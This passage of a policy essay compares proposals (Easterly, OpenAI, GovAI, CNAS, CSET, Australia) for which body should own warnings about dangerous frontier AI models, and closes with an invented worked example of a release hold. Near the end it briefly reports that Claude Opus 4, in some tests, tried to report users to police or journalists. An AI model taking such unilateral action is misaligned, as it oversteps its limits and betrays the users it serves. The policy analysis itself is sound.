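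Easterly thought the council would need no new agency or law. That would make it quick to set up, but without a new law the official would have no new power to make a company fix or withhold a model. The next president could also abolish the post. Easterly wanted one accountable official, but the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced about six weeks later, has four leaders, all of whom have other jobs.

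### A government tester that could not block a release

OpenAI's own plan for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), would make CAISI a permanent body whose director reported to a cabinet member. Once CAISI had enough staff, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, much as recipients of the European Systemic Risk Board's recommendations must act on them or explain why they haven't.

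CAISI would have a legal deadline for each evaluation. If it missed the deadline, even because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Two weeks later, Khan (2026) responded to the plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. She objected that this rule would restrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. Suppose CAISI can finish one evaluation a month and has two months to evaluate each model. If four companies each submit a model on the same day, CAISI finishes two in time, and the other two companies can release their models before it has evaluated them. Khan suggested a time-limited extension in place of automatic permission. She also noted that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times what it receives now, which would make missed deadlines less likely.

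OpenAI's section on incidents is weaker. It covers incidents involving deployed models, so a breakout during a test of an unreleased model might not count. Khan pointed out that it also lacks a threshold for reporting, a deadline, a named recipient and rules on confidentiality. She wrote that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

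Khan accepted that there is a legitimate reason to deny CAISI a veto, since a veto would put a single government censor between a company and its customers. Eight days after OpenAI's plan appeared, Anthropic instead proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes independent audits, incident reporting and an emergency authority, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

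### Reporting, coordination and investigation

In a September 2026 brief responding to the Hugging Face breach, GovAI recommended that mandatory reports cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use of its models. Serious cases would be investigated independently. Developers would have to preserve the data investigators need and plan how to fix each failure, and someone would check that they had fixed it. These changes would close most of the gaps that kept the July breach out of California's reporting system, but they mainly impose duties on developers. GovAI's main recommendations set no deadline for decisions by the authority that receives a report.

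The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had proposed a more elaborate division of labour in November 2025. Its report *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommended that CAISI lead on technical questions across the government. A working group under two White House offices, one for science and one for national security, would coordinate policy. The group would write playbooks in advance, listing the government's powers over each kind of danger and who needed to be told. It would also report to Congress every quarter.

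One proposal was a full-time board to investigate AI incidents, with the power to demand evidence from companies. It was modeled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had part-time members and no such power, and completed only three major investigations. That board's report on the May 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud came out in April 2024. Somebody else has to deal with a failure while it is happening, because a board that takes this long can only help prevent later ones.

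CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested a simpler arrangement. A body such as CAISI or the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, would receive sensitive reports and pass them to an agency that could use them. For instance, if an evaluator found that models were getting better at hacking, the finding might go to the Department of Homeland Security, which would also lead preparations for AI emergencies. Whistleblowers could report over a secure line. CSET separately recommended an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

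This would solve the problem of warnings going to the wrong place. But even if the receiving body did its job perfectly, the agency it forwarded a warning to could still ignore it.

### Australia's planned regulator

Sending a warning to the wrong address mattered in Australia, where OpenAI's message about the breach of a Medicare portal went to an inbox that officials checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

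On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would legislate for a new AI safety regulator. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier developers operating in the country would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, notify the government of incidents "rapidly", publish their safety frameworks, and keep up with new standards. The regulator could impose "significant penalties". The existing AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

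The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. One was to consider time limits for reporting misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and cyber incidents caused by AI agents.

The plan is stronger than the American ones because a single regulator would have legal power over the companies, but it is still a statement of policy. The government has yet to define "incident" and "rapidly", set the penalties or decide which companies the law covers. All six duties fall on developers, and nothing announced so far would require the regulator to answer a warning.

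| Proposal | Signals | Recipient | What it could do | Deadline for its answer | Who would check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly | Incidents, near misses, new capabilities | Weekly council, then a White House official | Order government tests, convene an emergency response | None | Nobody named |
| OpenAI | Tests before release, incidents with deployed models | CAISI for tests | Recommend safeguards | A time limit for tests, then the developer may release | The public, from published findings |
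| GovAI | Incidents and near misses, including internal ones | Authorities that already take reports | Investigate and follow up on repairs | None in its main recommendations | Nobody named in them |
| CNAS | Test results, company information, whistleblowers | CAISI and a White House working group | Use existing powers under prepared plans | None for a single warning | Congress, from quarterly reports |
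| CSET | Dangerous capabilities, incidents, whistleblowers | CAISI or the export control bureau | Pass the warning to another agency | None | Nobody named |
| Australia | Incidents and independent evaluations | The government and a new regulator | Penalise companies | None announced | Not yet announced |

### Objections to a single owner

An owner close to the president could treat companies according to how well it gets on with them. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that in June 2026, less than two weeks after the White House set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models, the administration banned access to Anthropic's Mythos worldwide and barred the release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Given the reported clashes between Anthropic and the government, Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought approval might depend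 at least as much on good relations as on safety.

Industry could also capture whoever owns the warnings. Khan noted that CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it was testing and would have to hire people who had worked for them.

Spreading the work over several agencies would not necessarily help. Before 2008 there were five federal banking regulators, and two of them depended on fees from banks that could switch to another regulator. It would help more to publish the danger thresholds in advance, apply them to every company, require written reasons, and have somebody outside the White House read those reasons. The objection holds against Easterly's version, in which the assessments are classified and nobody is named to check the official's decisions.

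Naming an owner may also lead other agencies to relax, as Sagan feared would happen with extra guards. Suppose the owner catches 90% of serious warnings. If every other agency stops looking, the remaining 10% are missed. If one keeps looking and catches half of those, the total caught rises to 95%. So even with an owner, at least one other agency should keep watching.

Fear of lawsuits is a more immediate problem. Egan and colleagues cite a report that lawyers advised one frontier developer not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because of the legal and regulatory risks. They also note that Anthropic was criticized after it disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, in some tests, tried to report users' misconduct to the police or journalists. Later tests found that other developers' models sometimes did the same. A company that looks for problems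 and admits them can therefore appear more dangerous than one that keeps quiet. The June ban may have given executives another reason not to mention a dangerous capability they find.

The usual reply is a safe harbour, a rule that limits how the government or a court can use what a company reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* paired this protection with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. GovAI wants to pilot safe harbours, and the Australian government has agreed to explore something similar, though its plan for the regulator did not mention a safe harbour. The protection should cover only the report, because if it also covered the harm, a company could avoid paying its victims by reporting what it had done to them.

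Companies might also be more candid with a recipient that cannot punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine safety-critical industries, discusses how reporting to a regulator differs from reporting to another kind of agency. But a recipient without enforcement powers needs a reliable way to pass urgent cases to someone who has those powers.

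Too many reports could exhaust the owner. Suppose 1,000 arrive each year and ten of them are serious. If the owner reads them all, she gets about four every working day. If her staff screen them first and pass on nine of the ten serious ones and, wrongly, 5% of the rest, she gets about 59 a year, or a little over one a week. That is manageable, but she misses one serious warning a year, so it is worth having somebody recheck a sample of the rejected reports.

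An owner also needs people who can tell whether a finding is sound. According to Egan and colleagues, OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares for a job on its evaluation team in late 2025. The highest salary in the equivalent part of CAISI's parent agency was about $164,000. Egan and colleagues proposed a budget of $59.2 million a year, enough for 100 staff, computing and outside contracts. The Australian Computer Society also worried that the planned regulator would lack qualified staff, and its chief executive asked, "Where are those people in the plan?"

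This is a strong reason to build the technical team before giving it large powers, but not much of a reason to leave AI warnings without an owner. Khan pointed out that there are only about five frontier developers, so one government team could plausibly assess them all. If no civilian body can judge a finding, Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect responsibility to pass to the intelligence agencies or the military, which are more secretive and have less experience regulating companies.

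### One owner, a lead with a backup, or several

A single owner is the fastest arrangement, and makes it easiest for an evaluator to know whom to call. But one mistaken person can then stop a correct warning. Israel's military intelligence chiefs did much the same in 1973, because they were sure that Egypt was not ready for war.

If several bodies each have a duty to answer a warning, it gets several independent assessments. But the bodies may disagree, and a company that receives one order to delay a release and two letters saying it can go ahead will not know what to do. Each body can also fulfil its duty by writing that another one is handling the matter. This arrangement suits slow dangers, such as a gradual loss of jobs or the spread of AI through the power grid, where there is time to argue and different departments are responsible for the remedies.

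For a model that a company plans to release next week, a lead body with a backup is probably better. The lead decides, while the backup receives the same warning on the same day, can object in writing, and takes over only if the lead misses its deadline. The two should not report to the same person, or one political decision could silence both. The British government has moved partly in this direction for national emergencies by giving the Cabinet Office a larger role alongside each lead department, but it has not set a deadline after which one takes over from the other.

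### A worked example

The following case is an illustration, with invented numbers, deadlines and legal powers.

A developer has promised in its published safety framework to add safeguards before releasing any model that, working alone, succeeds in at least 20% of simulated attacks on an electricity company. An outside evaluator tests the new model 50 times, and it succeeds 14 times, or 28%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 42%, so the model may not have reached the 20% threshold.

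The law makes the director of a government testing centre responsible for findings like this one and lets her delay a release. The head of an independent cybersecurity agency is her backup. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviews the files.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator sends the result to the director, the backup and the developer, with the number of attempts and the main doubts. The release goes on hold. |
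| 1 | The director confirms receipt and puts a named member of staff in charge. The developer must keep all its test records. |
| 3 | The developer objects that the simulated company had weaker defences than a real one. |
| 4 to 8 | Government testers strengthen the defences and run 200 attempts. The model succeeds 54 times, or 27%. The plausible range is now about 21% to 34%, all of it above the threshold. |
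| 9 | The backup reads the file and sends comments. |
| 10 | The director signs a written decision. |

The model has crossed the threshold, but the director still has to decide whether a delay is worth its cost. She estimates a 2% chance that an immediate release would lead to a serious attack, and that a delay would avert $5 billion in losses in that case, so the expected saving is $100 million. A 30-day delay would cost the developer and its customers about $40 million, so she orders one while the developer adds safeguards. If she had put the chance at 0.5%, the expected saving would have been only $25 million, and she would have allowed the release and written down why.

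If she has signed nothing by the end of day 10, the hold continues and the case passes to the backup, who has until day 20. If the backup also misses the deadline, the hold ends, and GAO tells Congress the same day that two officials failed to answer. This default avoids the automatic permission that Khan criticised, because one overworked office cannot let a model through by running out of time. But the hold has to end eventually, or an agency could keep a product off the market by not answering.

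On day 40 the government testers try again. With the new safeguards, the model succeeds in 6 of 200 attempts, or 3%, and the director allows the release.

The director also enters the case in a public record of false alarms. A delay that works prevents the disaster, so the absence of a disaster doesn't show that a warning was false. The record therefore lists whether a second test confirmed the first. Suppose that after a year it has 24 warnings, and second tests confirmed 11, contradicted 9 and were unclear on 4. If 6 of the 9 contradicted warnings came from the same evaluator, the director can ask that evaluator for more attempts before she delays another release.

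Each of the real proposals would leave this case unfinished at a different point.

- Easterly's council would discuss the finding within a week, and her official could order the second test. But the official could not hold the release, and would have no day 10.
- Under OpenAI's plan, the government would test the model and the developer would publish its response. The developer could still release the model whatever the director had concluded.
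- GovAI's rules would preserve the test records and make sure that somebody checked the repair. It is less clear that they would apply to a bad test result when nothing had escaped or gone wrong.
- The CNAS playbooks would tell the director which powers she had, and Congress would hear about the case within about three months. Nobody would have to decide it by a set date.
- CSET's receiving body would get the finding to the right agency on day 0 or 1, but none of the later steps would have to follow.
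- Australia's regulator could punish a developer that refused the second test. The government has not said whether it could delay a release, or when it would have to reply.

None of the six includes a record of false alarms among its main recommendations. Without such a record, an evaluator who is usually wrong would get the same hearing as one who is usually right.
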